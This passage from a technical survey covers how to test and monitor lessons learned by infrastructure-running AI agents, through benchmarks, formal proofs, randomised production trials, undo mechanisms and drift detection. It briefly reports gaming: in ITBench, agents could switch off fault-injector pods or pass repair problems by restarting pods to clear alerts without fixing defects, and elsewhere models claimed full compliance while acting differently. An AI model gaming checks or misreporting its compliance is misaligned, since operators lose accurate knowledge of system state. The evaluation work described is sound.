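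Generating many incidents is easy, but they may be similar. Clark and colleagues count 3,623 workable combinations of a fault and a component in SREGym, of which 3,475 come from applying the same 25 faults to each of 139 pods. A lesson that fails on a missing setting in one pod may fail on it in every pod, so 380 incidents drawn from 25 faults provide much less evidence than 380 unrelated incidents.

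The engineer can test a single lesson with fewer runs by measuring how often the agent takes the action it recommends. Suppose the agent restarts the payment pod in nine of ten database slowdowns with lesson A, and in one of ten without it. Chance would rarely produce so large a gap, even with only 20 runs in total. Overall success is a less sensitive measure because it also depends on everything else the agent does.

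### Memory tests from software work

Coding agents face similar problems with lessons that are out of date or too broad. *DreamBench-SWE* (Singh, 2026) tested a coding agent on 60 traps, each with three sessions on the same code. The first two supply evidence that the third depends on. In one type of trap, a reviewer requires an arbitrary marker in part of the code, and a hidden test passes only if the agent later reproduces it exactly. In others, the second session overturns an earlier fact about the software's structure, or a test fails for reasons unrelated to the code.

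Singh ran the agent, based on GPT-5.5, three times on each trap with each kind of memory.

| Memory | Runs passed, out of 180 |
|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| Session summaries | 21 |
| Lessons the agent drew from its sessions | 67 |
| Events stored word for word | 89 |
| Hybrid of word-for-word events and maintained notes | 95 |

The hybrid system sorted its notes by type, looked for contradictions and suppressed old entries. Its lead over simple word-for-word storage could easily be chance (p = 0.52). The two systems got the same result in 144 of the 180 paired runs, while only the hybrid passed in 21 and only the simpler memory passed in 15. Singh's main analysis also treats the 60 traps as the unit, since three attempts at the same trap are not independent. Showing that the two systems are equally good would require a different kind of test.

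Two groups of traps failed Singh's validity check. Four traps tested whether the agent would reject a false lesson, and two tested whether it would hold back when evidence was insufficient. The agent without memory passed all 18 runs of these traps, so they could not show a benefit from memory. The hybrid memory led the simpler one only when these traps were counted. Without them, the hybrid passed 86 of 162 runs and the simpler memory passed 89.

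On those six traps, the agent with word-for-word memory failed all 18 runs that it had passed without memory. Six traps are too few to show how common this kind of harm is, and their design may have exaggerated it, but an engineer should still look for it in the healthy-state cases.

Singh repeated part of the study under a new plan. Word-for-word storage passed 82 runs, down from 89, and the hybrid passed 83, down from 95. The hybrid's total fell by 12 between the two studies, twice its original lead of six, although the hosted model may also have changed. A commercial memory service that stored the text literally passed 97, but its lead over the simpler memory did not hold up under a stricter analysis. Singh also planned two comparisons to find out why some memories worked better, but the necessary configurations failed their entry checks and never ran.

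Memory probably matters more in *DreamBench-SWE* than it would in infrastructure. A coding agent can't guess an arbitrary marker, but an infrastructure agent can often find a fault by investigating the live system. That may be why SDO's memory saved time without raising its success rate, while most kinds of trap in the benchmark were nearly impossible without memory.

### Proofs for small controllers

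An engineer can't test every case, but for a small controller with learned weights, formal verification can sometimes cover every case in a stated range. The engineer writes a requirement, and a program either proves that the controller meets it or finds an input for which the controller violates it.

Take a controller that adds or removes servers. Its inputs are latency and traffic, both scaled from 0 to 1. A positive output adds servers and a negative one removes them:

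output = max(0, latency + traffic − 1) − 0.5 × max(0, 0.4 − latency)

The engineer wants to prove that the controller never removes servers when latency is 0.5 or more. In that range, the second "max" is always 0 and the first can't be negative, so the output can't be negative either. This proves the requirement for every combination of inputs in the range, including untested ones. If the engineer extends the range down to 0.3, the proof fails, because with latency at 0.3 and no traffic, the output is −0.05 and the controller removes servers.

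Many neural networks consist of "max" units like these, joined by multiplication and addition. Each unit is either at zero or active, so a verifier can examine the combinations of states one by one. Two units have four combinations, and 100 have more than 10³⁰. Verifiers can exclude many combinations at once, but the work still grows quickly with the size of the network.

*Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning (2021)* applied this approach to three real designs, using a verifier called whiRL 2.0. One was Aurora, a controller introduced in *Internet Congestion Control via Deep Reinforcement Learning (2018)* that uses measurements such as latency and throughput to choose how fast to send data. The others were the video controller Pensieve and DeepRM, which schedules computing resources. The neural networks were small enough for the researchers to run everything on a six-core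 desktop computer.

A controller acts repeatedly, so a proof about one decision may not be enough. The researchers used bounded model checking, which searches all sequences up to a fixed length, on all three controllers. For Aurora and Pensieve, they also used k-induction, which can cover sequences of any length by proving that whenever the requirement has held for k steps in a row, it also holds for the next step.

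More recent work builds the proof into training or examines behavior outside the training conditions. *Canopy (2024)* notes that controllers trained for ordinary performance can break important requirements in the worst case, so its method checks the whole range of possible outputs during training. *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains (2024)* examined how more than 100 versions of Aurora, all trained with one sender, one receiver and one link, would behave outside that setting. *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking (2026)* continued the research on what to prove about such controllers.

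A proof holds only for the stated requirement, input range and weights. The server controller could satisfy its latency requirement and still add servers every morning for no reason. If the latency sensor is faulty, the controller can respond correctly to the reported latency but still take the wrong action for the real service.

These proofs don't extend to a language-model agent that runs infrastructure. Its network is much larger, and its inputs are logs, code and notes. An engineer can define "latency between 0.5 and 1" exactly, but not "all logs that a memory leak could produce". The agent also outputs commands whose effects depend on the live system, so an engineer would have to model that system too to prove that the agent never interrupts a payment. Engineers can more realistically verify the small programs around the agent, such as one that blocks a restart when only one copy of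 a service is running.

### What injected faults leave out

Injected faults tend to be easier than the failures that cause long outages. SREGym includes 34 problems from older benchmarks, 43 similar ones and 13 with new kinds of failure, such as hardware faults and several faults at once. The table gives the share of runs without unrelated disturbances in which the agent both diagnosed and repaired the fault.

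| Agent and model | Older problems | Similar problems | New kinds of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.8% | 70.5% | 28.2% |
| STRATUS, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.7% | 58.9% | 17.9% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 57.8% | 61.2% | 15.4% |
| STRATUS, Kimi K2.5 | 27.5% | 32.6% | 10.3% |

The last column is imprecise because it covers only 13 problems, with three runs each. Claude Code's result on the new failures, for example, rose from 28.2 to 48.7 per cent when Clark and colleagues added disturbances, which should have made the task harder. But all four agents did much worse on the new failures, and later models would have to close a large gap.

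In one of the new problems, a disk returned occasional read errors, and none of nine runs by three agents identified the fault. The agents blamed the application or its traffic and never proposed checking the disk. An agent that learned from such an incident would probably store a lesson about the wrong layer of the system.

Another group of problems involves metastable failures, in which a service stays overloaded after the original trigger has gone. In one, a brief shortage of processing power causes requests to time out after 50 milliseconds. The service retries each request up to 30 times, and the retries keep it overloaded. The agents often found the bad retry setting but never identified how it interacted with the limit on computing resources. Correcting the setting and then restarting the affected services sometimes restored the system. A restart can therefore be part of a correct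 repair, and an engineer whose test set lacks these failures might reject every lesson that recommends one.

Production systems also contain unrelated faults. Clark and colleagues imitated these by briefly pausing pods, delaying network traffic or overloading machines during some runs. Every agent diagnosed fewer faults under these conditions. The agents tended to settle on the first plausible anomaly, and sometimes dismissed evidence of the real fault because it didn't fit. Adding disturbances to the four sets would show whether a lesson makes this habit worse.

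Slow failures are harder to include. SREGym gives an agent 30 minutes, which is too short to show that a leak returns six hours after a restart. An engineer can speed up a leak by sending more traffic, but the extra traffic may also cause other faults.

Some failures start outside the company that runs the agent. If the bank that processes a payment company's card payments has an outage, the company can't repair it, and the right response may be to queue payments and wait. Every problem in SREGym includes a defect for the agent to repair, so an agent that learns from or is tested on only such problems never sees a case in which it should leave the system alone.

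An agent may also learn features of the benchmark. Clark and colleagues report that in two older benchmarks, AIOpsLab and ITBench, the programs that inject faults run in pods that an agent can recognise and switch off. In ITBench, an agent could also pass eight of 18 repair problems by repeatedly restarting pods, which clears the alert without removing the defect. Lesson A would look good in ITBench. SREGym hides its fault injectors from the agent and checks the state of the system instead of the alerts.

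Li and colleagues generated SDO's training incidents and its known-fault tests from the same templates, so even with the injector hidden, a detector could succeed by recognising how a template usually breaks a service. An engineer could test for this by producing the same fault differently in the training and test incidents. For a missing ConfigMap, the engineer might delete the ConfigMap in every training incident, but leave it in place in the test incidents and misspell its name in the service's settings.

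## Comparing lessons on live systems

A test copy contains only the faults that engineers thought to put in it. To find out whether a lesson works on real failures, a company has to compare it with an alternative on its live service, where a bad lesson can hurt customers. The company can approach that comparison in steps, each of which supports a different claim.

Zhao and colleagues grade evidence from E0 (an untested idea) to E4 (a controlled comparison of outcomes in production). They also rank the tests by how much the agent can affect. The table combines the two scales and applies them to one lesson, "roll back when memory has climbed steadily since the release".

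| Step | Grade | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal only | E0 | The lesson is clear enough to test | Whether it works at all |
| Offline data | E1 | The agent applies the lesson to the right cases in a labelled set | Whether a rollback repairs anything |
| Replay | E2 | The lesson's condition fits the company's own past incidents | What a different action would have done |
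| Sandbox | E1 | A rollback repairs an injected leak | Whether real leaks behave the same way |
| Shadow mode | E3 | The agent recognises leaks as they happen | What its recommended action would have done |
| Canary | E4 | Rollbacks improve recovery, with acceptable side effects, on a small part of the live service | Whether the result holds elsewhere |

A later step can have a lower grade than the one before it. A sandbox comes after replay because the agent can make changes in it, but it has a lower grade because its faults are artificial.

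Grade E3 also covers user studies and tools that a company has put into production. This evidence shows that people use a system, but not that it improves outcomes. Twelve of the 22 systems that Zhao and colleagues audited had some E3 evidence, but most of it was about advice or investigation.

Zhao and colleagues limit claims to the highest step tested, and they grade only the evaluated component. Running a data collector in production does not raise the grade of a diagnosis tested offline. By the same reasoning, a year of using the agent in production is no evidence for a lesson it stored last week.

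### What shadow mode cannot observe

In shadow mode, the agent follows live incidents and records what it would do, but it cannot change anything. The payment company could count how often lesson A, "restart the pod when latency rises", would have led to a restart while memory was flat. It could also compare the agent's diagnoses with what engineers later found, and catch false alarms on healthy services. Old incident records mostly omit such false alarms because people don't open tickets for services that work.

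The company could not learn whether the agent's repairs would have worked. Suppose latency rises at noon, the agent recommends a rollback, and the engineer on call restarts the pod instead. The service is healthy at 12:05 but slow again by six. The record contains only the result of the restart. A rollback might have fixed the latency for good or immediately broken payments.

Looking only at incidents where the agent and the engineer agreed does not solve this. If they agreed on 70 of 100 incidents and 63 of those recovered, the 90 per cent success rate measures how well the engineers' choices worked, probably in easier cases. The lesson would have changed the action taken only in the other 30 incidents, and the record doesn't show how those would have turned out if the lesson had been followed.

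The problem also grows during an incident. Once the engineer has restarted the pod, memory use is low and the queues are shorter, so the agent's next recommendation responds to a situation that its own first action might never have produced.

### Why old records mislead

Engineers acted in past incidents, so their records seem to contain the missing outcomes. The system in *Incident Memory* extracts playbooks from such records and flags actions that appear disproportionately often in slow cases. In one worked example, it draws on 23 resolved cases of a sudden rise in payment latency and recommends checking upstream services, validating the data schema, rolling back the release and verifying the measurements. It warns against restarting the service, which appears in 73 per cent of the slow cases and wastes 12 minutes on average.

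This is weaker evidence against lesson A than it looks, because the example does not include the share of fast cases with a restart, and the slow cases are only some of the 23. The researchers also applied the method to their log of real IT service cases, where it flagged 94 actions across 35 groups of similar incidents. Cases containing a flagged action took ten times as long to resolve on average. The logged actions are steps such as reassigning a case or changing its status, so the tenfold gap is not evidence about restarts.

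The gap could exist even if the flagged actions wasted no time, because hard incidents take longer and also lead people to try more things. Difficulty is a confounder, meaning that it affects both the choice of action and the outcome. For example, there might be 50 easy incidents that last 20 minutes each and 50 hard ones that last 200, whether or not staff restart anything. If staff restart something in 10 of the easy incidents and 40 of the hard ones, incidents with a restart will last 164 minutes on average and those without one will last 56.

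The researchers acknowledge that harder incidents may both take longer and require more exploratory actions, and that their mechanism flags actions without establishing causation. They also decline to claim that their system shortens incidents in the real log. A case lasting ten times as long also leaves more time for any given action to occur, which is another reason for caution.

Comparing similar incidents helps, so the system compares only those with the same measurement, direction of change, size of change and time of week. But a memory leak and a slow database can match on all four, so a group can still mix incidents that need different repairs.

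### Assigning repairs at random

Random assignment removes confounding because the difficulty of an incident cannot influence a random draw. When the alert arrives, a small program outside the agent chooses between the permitted repairs with known probabilities and records the choice and its probability. A language-model agent should not make the draw itself, since nobody knows the probabilities of its choices.

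Engineers can then estimate how well a lesson would have done by looking only at the incidents where the program happened to take the action that the lesson would have chosen. Each of those outcomes counts as 1 for a healthy service and 0 for an unhealthy one:

estimated success = (1 ÷ n) × sum of (outcome ÷ probability of the action taken)

The sum covers the matching incidents, and *n* is the number of all incidents. Statisticians call this the inverse-propensity estimate. Dividing by the probability makes up for the incidents in which the program chose something else. If the program rolls back one time in five, each rollback counts as five incidents.

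In a hypothetical trial, the payment company has 100 incidents. For each one, the program restarts the pod with probability 0.8 or rolls back the release with probability 0.2. By chance, this produces exactly 80 restarts and 20 rollbacks.

| Repair | Incidents | Healthy after 5 minutes | Estimate | Healthy after 24 hours | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart | 80 | 72 | 0.90 | 24 | 0.30 |
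| Rollback | 20 | 12 | 0.60 | 16 | 0.80 |

For rollbacks after 24 hours, the calculation is 16 ÷ 0.2 = 80, and 80 ÷ 100 = 0.80. Which repair scores better depends on the recovery window, because the leak returns after a restart, while a rollback takes longer to deploy but usually lasts. An agent that scored its repairs after five minutes would learn lesson A even from a perfectly randomised trial.

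At the 24-hour check, the company should count a repair as successful only if the service is healthy and nobody had to repair it again. Otherwise, if a restart fails after six hours and an engineer then rolls back the release, the restart would count as a success even though the rollback fixed the service.

When every incident has the same probabilities, the estimate equals the simple success rate, 16 out of 20. The formula is more useful for a lesson with conditions. Suppose memory had climbed in 60 of the 100 incidents. The program rolled back 12 of these, and all 12 were healthy a day later. In the 40 incidents with flat memory, it restarted 32, and 20 of those were healthy. The company can then estimate the success rate of the lesson "roll back if memory has climbed, otherwise restart" without ever having run it. The estimate is (12 ÷ 0.2 + 20 ÷ 0.8) ÷ 100 = 0.85.

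The estimate is less stable for rare actions. One rollback with a different ending would move it by five percentage points, while one restart would move it by 1.25. With 20 rollbacks, a 95 per cent confidence interval around 0.80 runs from about 0.58 to 0.92. That is narrow enough to distinguish rollbacks from restarts after 24 hours, but too wide to tell whether 0.85 is really better than 0.80.

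An agent that responds to every incident with a restart produces no evidence about rollbacks. None of its incidents includes a rollback, and the estimate would have to divide by the probability that the agent chooses one, which is zero. More restarts would not help, so any belief the agent holds about rollbacks must come from another source.

A canary limits the damage such a trial can do. The company might include only one region, or one incident in 20, and stop the trial if failed payments pass a set limit. Zhao and colleagues recommend starting with an action that is frequent, reversible and automatically testable. The company should still assign repairs at random within the canary. If it tries the new lesson only in its quietest region and compares recovery there with recovery in its busiest region, traffic could explain the difference.

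### Narya's trials on Microsoft's servers

Microsoft began running trials of this kind in June 2019 with Narya, a system designed to prevent server failures in the company's Azure cloud. Narya is old by the standards of AI agents and does not use a language model, but Zhao and colleagues call it the only E4 result in the literature they reviewed.

*Predictive and Adaptive Failure Mitigation to Avert Production Cloud VM Interruptions* (Levy, Yao and colleagues, 2020) describes Narya, which combines 51 hand-written rules with a learned model to predict which servers will soon fail. Each server hosts virtual machines, the software-defined computers that customers rent. About 79 per cent of Narya's predictions were right, and it predicted about half of the failures.

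Microsoft had previously treated every suspect server the same way. It stopped placing new virtual machines on the server, moved the existing ones off if it could, waited seven days, forced out the rest and sent the server for repair. Since it never tried anything else, it could not tell whether another plan would have disrupted customers less.

Narya chose from a list of predefined plans. It could steer new virtual machines away from the server, block them, move the running ones, reload the server's operating system while preserving their state, or send the server for diagnosis. It could also do nothing, which gave the researchers a baseline for whether acting on a prediction helped. For each type of predicted failure, Narya compared two or more plans in five steps:

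1. It assigned the server to a plan by a calculation on the server's identifier and the experiment's name, which spread servers evenly between the plans. A server flagged twice got the same plan both times, because the first action could affect the second outcome.
2. It counted interruptions to customers' virtual machines, including those on the servers that received them. Otherwise a plan could look good by moving the trouble elsewhere.
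3. It started counting when it made the decision, not when the action happened. A plan that takes days to begin would otherwise escape blame for interruptions in the meantime.
4. It waited between ten and 30 days for the result, depending on the plan.
5. Once a statistical test showed that one plan caused fewer interruptions, it used that plan for all servers of that type and kept monitoring.

Some experiments used a bandit, a more flexible method that shifts towards the better plan during the trial. If the evidence so far gives a plan a 70 per cent chance of being the best, the bandit chooses it 70 per cent of the time. Narya recorded these probabilities, which the inverse-propensity estimate requires. It could also reserve a minimum share of choices for each plan, usually 5 or 10 per cent, to keep collecting evidence about the weaker ones. Applying the estimate to data from February and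 March 2020, Levy and colleagues calculated that bandits would have caused 14.4 per cent fewer interruptions than the fixed groups in the ongoing experiments.

The paper's summary reports 15 months in production for Narya and an average reduction in interruptions of 26 per cent. That average is an estimate (26.2 per cent) for March 2020 across nine experiments. It compares Narya with the old plan and covers only interruptions from the targeted hardware failures. Monthly reductions mostly ranged from 20 to 40 per cent. Choosing the best tested plan every time would have reduced these interruptions by 35.4 per cent.

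The comparison with the old plan became harder to interpret as the servers changed. In July 2020, the savings jumped because a firmware update caused one rule to flag many healthy servers, all of which the old plan would have treated as failing. Levy and colleagues also published a corrected figure that assumes engineers would have fixed the old plan.

Individual trials corrected several expectations. After a certain disk error, 85 per cent of servers failed within seven days, so the researchers expected a clear benefit from moving virtual machines away. At first, moving them made no significant difference, because the servers often failed too quickly or the disk was already too damaged. After more than four months the benefit was clear, with savings of about 28 per cent for that error. Reloading the operating system had looked promising for the same error in a few offline tests, but it failed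 on all 51 live servers where Narya tried it, because the servers did not meet its preconditions.

Narya's results also support a long recovery window. The bandit reduced interruptions by 8.50 per cent on average across several experiments when it waited for the full observation period, compared with 7.12 per cent when it scored each action on the day the action finished. Microsoft's *Azure's shift-left solution for preventing workload downtime* describes a system that builds on Narya and became operational in 2024. According to the company, the system reduced reboots by over 36 per cent.

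### Undoing a failed trial

Even a small trial will sometimes make an outage worse. STRATUS limits this harm by reversing repairs that fail. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, treat each repair plan as a transaction, meaning a group of commands that the agent either keeps or reverses as a whole. The agent records the state of the system and runs up to 20 commands. It then compares a severity score from before and after:

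severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service agreements + w₃ × unhealthy machines

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are positive and reflect how serious each kind of problem is. If severity ends no higher than it started, STRATUS keeps the changes. If severity ends higher, or the system has crashed, another part of STRATUS restores the recorded state. In one example from Chen and colleagues, the agent installs a faulty version of a program and severity rises from 15 to 24 and then 30, so STRATUS undoes the commands and severity returns to 15. In another, severity rises from 12 to 18 while the agent empties a machine but ends at 9, so STRATUS keeps the change.

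Chen and colleagues prove that severity between transactions never exceeds its level at the start of the incident. The proof assumes that only one agent changes the system at a time, that undo restores the earlier state exactly, and that each transaction has a limited length. It also assumes that the system does not change while agents are only reading from it. In a live outage, traffic can rise or a leak can grow during that time, increasing severity without any action from the agent.

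STRATUS enforces these assumptions as far as it can. It records the earlier state of each resource it changes and undoes the changes in reverse order. It refuses commands that it cannot undo and replaces some dangerous ones, for example by moving a file to a backup instead of deleting it. This approach suits Kubernetes, which continually adjusts the running system to match a recorded description. However, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo remains difficult for an application's own data and for interactions with outside systems. For example, STRATUS cannot take back a confirmation email or change the fact that customers' payments failed while severity stood at 30.

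Undoing changes is harder when several systems or agents are involved. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) notes that one agent task may edit files, add database records, change settings and call a web service, and that each of these systems keeps old versions in its own way, if at all. When two agents write to the same data, reversing one agent's work must not erase the other's. The paper proposes labeling every change with the task that caused it. The software could then restore an old version where one exists and otherwise take a compensating action, such as a refund.

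The rule for keeping a change is also a weak test of a lesson. Restarting the leaking payment pod clears the alert, so STRATUS would keep the restart, and the leak would return long after the transaction had ended. The rule also keeps actions that achieve nothing, because they don't raise severity. An operator could hold the transaction open for 24 hours, but no other agent could change the system in that time, and undoing the transaction might erase a day of engineers' legitimate changes.

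The evidence for STRATUS is graded E1. STRATUS solved at least 1.5 times as many repair problems as earlier agents on the AIOpsLab and ITBench benchmarks, but both have the weaknesses that Clark and colleagues identified. Undo could make a randomised trial safer, but only the trial's comparison would show which repair is better.

### When random assignment is unacceptable

A company should not assign repairs at random if one of them could do irreversible harm. For example, a rollback past a change in the format of the payment data could do such harm. Random assignment is also hard to defend when good evidence already favours one repair, or when an outage is so severe that the harm from each extra minute outweighs the benefit of what the company would learn. Narya excluded actions that were dangerous for particular failures before choosing.

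Narya also had an advantage over most incident responders because its servers had not failed yet. *Deoxys* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) dealt with Azure servers that had already stopped responding, and chose between rebooting the server and redeploying its virtual machines to another one. The researchers ruled out assigning these actions at random on a large scale because the wrong choice could prolong the outage for many customers.

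Instead, they estimated the effect of each action from one month of records covering 20,218 failures. One model predicted the downtime from the server's diagnostic signals, such as its error codes and the number of virtual machines. Another predicted which action Microsoft's old policy would take. A third related the first model's prediction errors to the second's. In effect, this compared similar servers that had received different actions.

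This works only if the records include everything that influenced both the choice and the outcome. That is fairly plausible here because the old policy was a program that chose from recorded signals. It is much less plausible for a payment company whose engineers might roll back a release after a colleague mentions a suspicious change. The records also need examples of both actions in similar cases.

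Zhang and colleagues then tested the new system live. From February to June 2023, in 23 regions, they randomly assigned each server to either Deoxys or the old policy, which then chose the action. This comparison therefore never required overriding a policy's choice for a server. When Deoxys's predictions were uncertain and differed little between actions, it fell back on the old policy. The researchers also set aside two small random groups of servers, one always rebooted and the other always redeployed.

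| Policy | Failures | Reduction in average downtime with Deoxys |
|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 845 | 53% |
| Always reboot | 98 | 63% |
| Always redeploy | 106 | 24% |

Deoxys handled 802 failures, and its interruption rate was 49.5 per cent lower than the old policy's. This appears to meet the definition of E4, which would make it a second controlled production result alongside Narya.

The analysis of past failures suggested that the old policy redeployed too often, since it recommended switching from redeploying to rebooting more than three times as often as the reverse. Yet the table implies that, in a small live group, always redeploying led to about 38 per cent less downtime than the old policy. Chance may explain some of this difference, as the group had only 106 failures, but the result is still a reason to check estimates from records against a small live trial wherever one is safe.

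The payment company could compare policies in the same way. It could assign each incident to the agent with the new lesson or the agent without it, and apply the same safety limits to both. It could also randomise only the steps after service is restored. After every leak, the agent would restart the pod at once so that customers could pay, and the program would then choose at random whether to roll back immediately or wait for an engineer to investigate.

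Both designs need enough incidents. A company with six memory leaks a year would take almost 17 years to collect 100, and by then it would be running different software. It could pool leaks from all its services if the lesson is meant to apply to all of them. Otherwise, it would have to rely on injected leaks and shadow mode, and have an engineer approve each rollback.

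## Detecting drift towards wrong lessons

Drift is a change over time in the system, the lessons or the agent's behaviour that makes earlier checks unreliable, so a lesson that passed every test in April may be wrong by October. Suppose the payment company's agent repaired 80 per cent of incidents in April but only 65 per cent in October. A dashboard will show the fall, but the remedy depends on the cause. Deleting recent lessons won't help if the cause is a change the vendor made to the model.

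### Four causes of the same fall

The infrastructure may have changed, for instance because the company moved to a new database. The agent may have changed its stored lessons, perhaps by merging two notes and losing a condition. A newer version of the model may be reading the lessons. Or the owner may have changed the standard of success by requiring repairs to last eight hours instead of ten minutes, so restarts that used to pass now fail.

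An engineer can separate these causes by putting back one old part at a time. The company therefore needs to keep copies of the April memory, model version, health checks and application.

| What changed | Test | Result if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Standard of success | Score April's records with both versions of the checks | The same repairs pass the old checks and fail the new ones |
| Stored lessons | Give today's agent the April memory | Success returns to about 80 per cent |
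| Model | Give today's memory to the April model | Success returns to about 80 per cent |
| Infrastructure | Run the April agent on the old application and on the current one, with the same faults | It repairs 80 per cent on the old application and 65 per cent on the current one |

Rescoring old records is the cheapest of these tests because the agent doesn't have to run again.

Several parts may have changed together, and memory and model can interact because a new model may read old notes differently. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (Goyal and Ray, 2026) measured this interaction with two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each model answered questions about 48 invented histories, using its own notes and then the other model's. Inheriting notes raised accuracy by 9.91 percentage points in one direction and lowered it by 13.28 in the other. These shifts largely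 cancel out, and the planned test of the average found no loss above the study's five-point threshold. But a company that upgrades its model moves in only one direction, so it has to test that direction.

Vendors can also change a model without changing its name. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. If the payment company can't get the April model back, it can at least compare today's actions with the ones it recorded in April.

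Asking a model whether it still follows the rules cannot replace testing its decisions. Kang and Hsu (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, gave three models the same memory and rules in 5,760 runs across 12 regulated fields. Every model claimed full compliance, but their decisions under pressure differed. Switching models changed behaviour significantly in only some cases.

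Infrastructure can change just as quietly. *Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* (2026) describes a production agent whose data source switched from percentages to decimals, so that 75 became 0.75. A detector that fires above 75 would have stopped firing. A second agent that reviewed the logs in batches detected the shift in values.

*Experience Rot* (2026) examines this kind of change by keeping an agent's experience fixed and altering its environment. In one type of change, a number from 1 to 4 takes on a new meaning, but its range and the tool's description stay the same. The paper also cites results from ProEvolve, which produces linked versions of an environment for the same tasks. Records from earlier versions reduced tool calls but did not raise success, and in several settings they lowered it. An agent with outdated lessons can therefore look more efficient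 while succeeding less often.

### Signals and how they mislead

Lesson A, "restart the pod when latency rises", can have the same effect on average repair time. Suppose the company has six memory leaks a year. Without lesson A, the agent fixes each leak by rolling back the faulty release, which takes 40 minutes. With lesson A, it restarts the pod in five minutes, but the leak returns. This happens five times before an engineer rolls back the release.

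| | Without lesson A | With lesson A |
|---|---|---|
| Original leaks | 6 | 6 |
| Recurrences | 0 | 30 |
| Incidents recorded | 6 | 36 |
| Average repair time | 40 minutes | 11 minutes |
| Total repair time | 240 minutes | 390 minutes |

The average falls by almost three quarters, although the service spends more time under repair. The company would see the problem if it measured repair time per original leak, which rises from 40 minutes to 65.

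Faults that return sooner are a more direct sign of a bad lesson, but traffic also affects how soon they return. A leak that takes six hours to fill the memory may take three if traffic doubles. An engineer can correct for this by counting requests between failures instead of hours. Frequent releases can hide recurrences, because each release restarts the pods.

The share of a detector's alarms that are false can rise even if the detector works as well as before. Suppose it fires ten times a month, nine times for a real fault and once by mistake. If developers fix the fault, only the false alarm remains, and the share rises from 10 to 100 per cent. The company should therefore also track the number of false alarms per month.

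SDO collects evidence about its detectors in an append-only outcome log. Each incident response is marked as a success, a false positive or a false negative. A false negative can be recorded when a human operator sends the responder to a fault that the health checks missed. The log can also provide evidence for larger corrections. Detectors that repeatedly fire together may share a root cause and need merging, while a detector that leads to different repairs may need splitting.

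But the responder itself decides whether a playbook applied. If it believes lesson A, the log will record a success each time a detector suggests a restart and the alert clears. The log is therefore much less likely to reveal a playbook that the responder wrongly trusts than a detector that suggests the wrong playbook.

A shift in the mix of actions needs similar care to interpret. If restarts rise from 20 to 50 per cent of repairs, lesson A may be spreading, or the service may have had more faults for which a restart is correct. Comparing only incidents with the same confirmed cause would help to distinguish these explanations.

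How often engineers override the agent depends on how closely they are paying attention. The override rate can fall because the agent has improved or because tired staff approve everything, and it can rise because a more cautious engineer has joined the rota. A second engineer could review a random sample of the decisions that nobody overrode.

Some monitoring schemes combine such signals into one number. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) proposes a stability score with 12 components and reports drift when the score stays below 0.75 for three consecutive windows of 50 interactions. The rate of human intervention carries only about 7 per cent of the weight. If that component fell from perfect to zero and nothing else changed, a score of 0.94 would drop to about 0.87 and trigger no alarm.

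Rath also reports task success of 87.3 per cent in stable systems and 50.6 per cent in drifting ones. These figures come from simulated workflows, so they are not evidence of how often or how badly deployed agents drift.

### Rerunning a fixed set of incidents

Rerunning the same test incidents after every change to the memory or the model keeps the faults constant, but the agent's results will still vary. *Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?* (2026) measures this variation in an already released financial research agent. The agent answered the same 18 questions seven times with nothing changed between runs, and the same judge scored every run against 149 criteria. The agent met between 105 and 123 of them. From one run to the next, between 15 and 28 criteria switched between pass and fail.

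The best and worst runs differed by 12 percentage points, yet one of the agent's default rules accepted any change that raised the pass rate by a single point in one run. An engineer using such a rule would often adopt a new lesson because of a chance improvement. The engineer should first run the unchanged agent several times to learn its normal range. Repeated runs also help separate stable faults from random ones. The finance agent read the wrong period's filing for Amazon in six of the seven runs, but made the same error for three other companies in only some runs.

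A steady pass rate can hide changes that cancel out. *RADE* (2026) proposes a statistic that would reveal some of them:

drift = share of test cases in which the old and new versions choose different kinds of outcome

Suppose the April and October agents each repair 80 of 100 test incidents, but in 20 incidents one restarts a pod and the other rolls back a release. The drift is 0.20, even though the pass rate is the same. An engineer can read those 20 cases and decide which agent was right in each.

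This statistic also needs a baseline for how often an unchanged agent disagrees with itself. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou found that the same model version disagreed with itself 2.8 and 7.0 per cent of the time in their tests of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If the April agent disagrees with itself in 15 incidents out of 100, a drift of 0.20 is weak evidence of change. The statistic also misses differences within one kind of outcome, since rolling back the wrong release counts the same as rolling back the right one.

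A fixed set of test cases goes out of date as the infrastructure changes, so *RADE* recommends also testing each update on a fresh set. The fixed set shows whether the agent can still do what it used to do, but a fresh set is needed to check whether that is enough for the current infrastructure.

### Following a deployed agent

*Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) studies drift in Zara, a voice-and-video agent that conducts live job interviews for the recruitment firm micro1. The study covers March to September 2026, when Zara conducted roughly 32,000 to 91,000 interviews a week. On 12 April, 16 July and 29 July, the firm released changes that could affect Zara's behaviour.

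The researchers also examine three dates on which the model's vendor launched new products. Micro1 used fixed model versions, so these launches changed nothing in Zara and can serve as placebo dates. If Zara's behaviour appears to jump on one of them, something else must have caused it, perhaps the mix of candidates. This check is valuable because the number of interviews nearly doubled during the study.

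This design makes it easier to trace a change in behaviour to a release than to a specific part of that release. The April release included a new voice model setting, a rewritten selector for synthetic speech and a large rewrite of the prompt, so any of the three could explain a jump on that date. The payment company could avoid this problem by changing its agent's memory, model and health checks on different days and recording each date.

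Monitoring an agent in production can also expose mistakes that testing missed. *Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* describes a production system in which one tool passed its offline evaluation but returned a high rate of positive results once deployed. The agent that reviewed the logs flagged it.

### An alarm for a failing detector

A few false alarms in a row may be due to chance. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) adds up the evidence after each firing and raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold.

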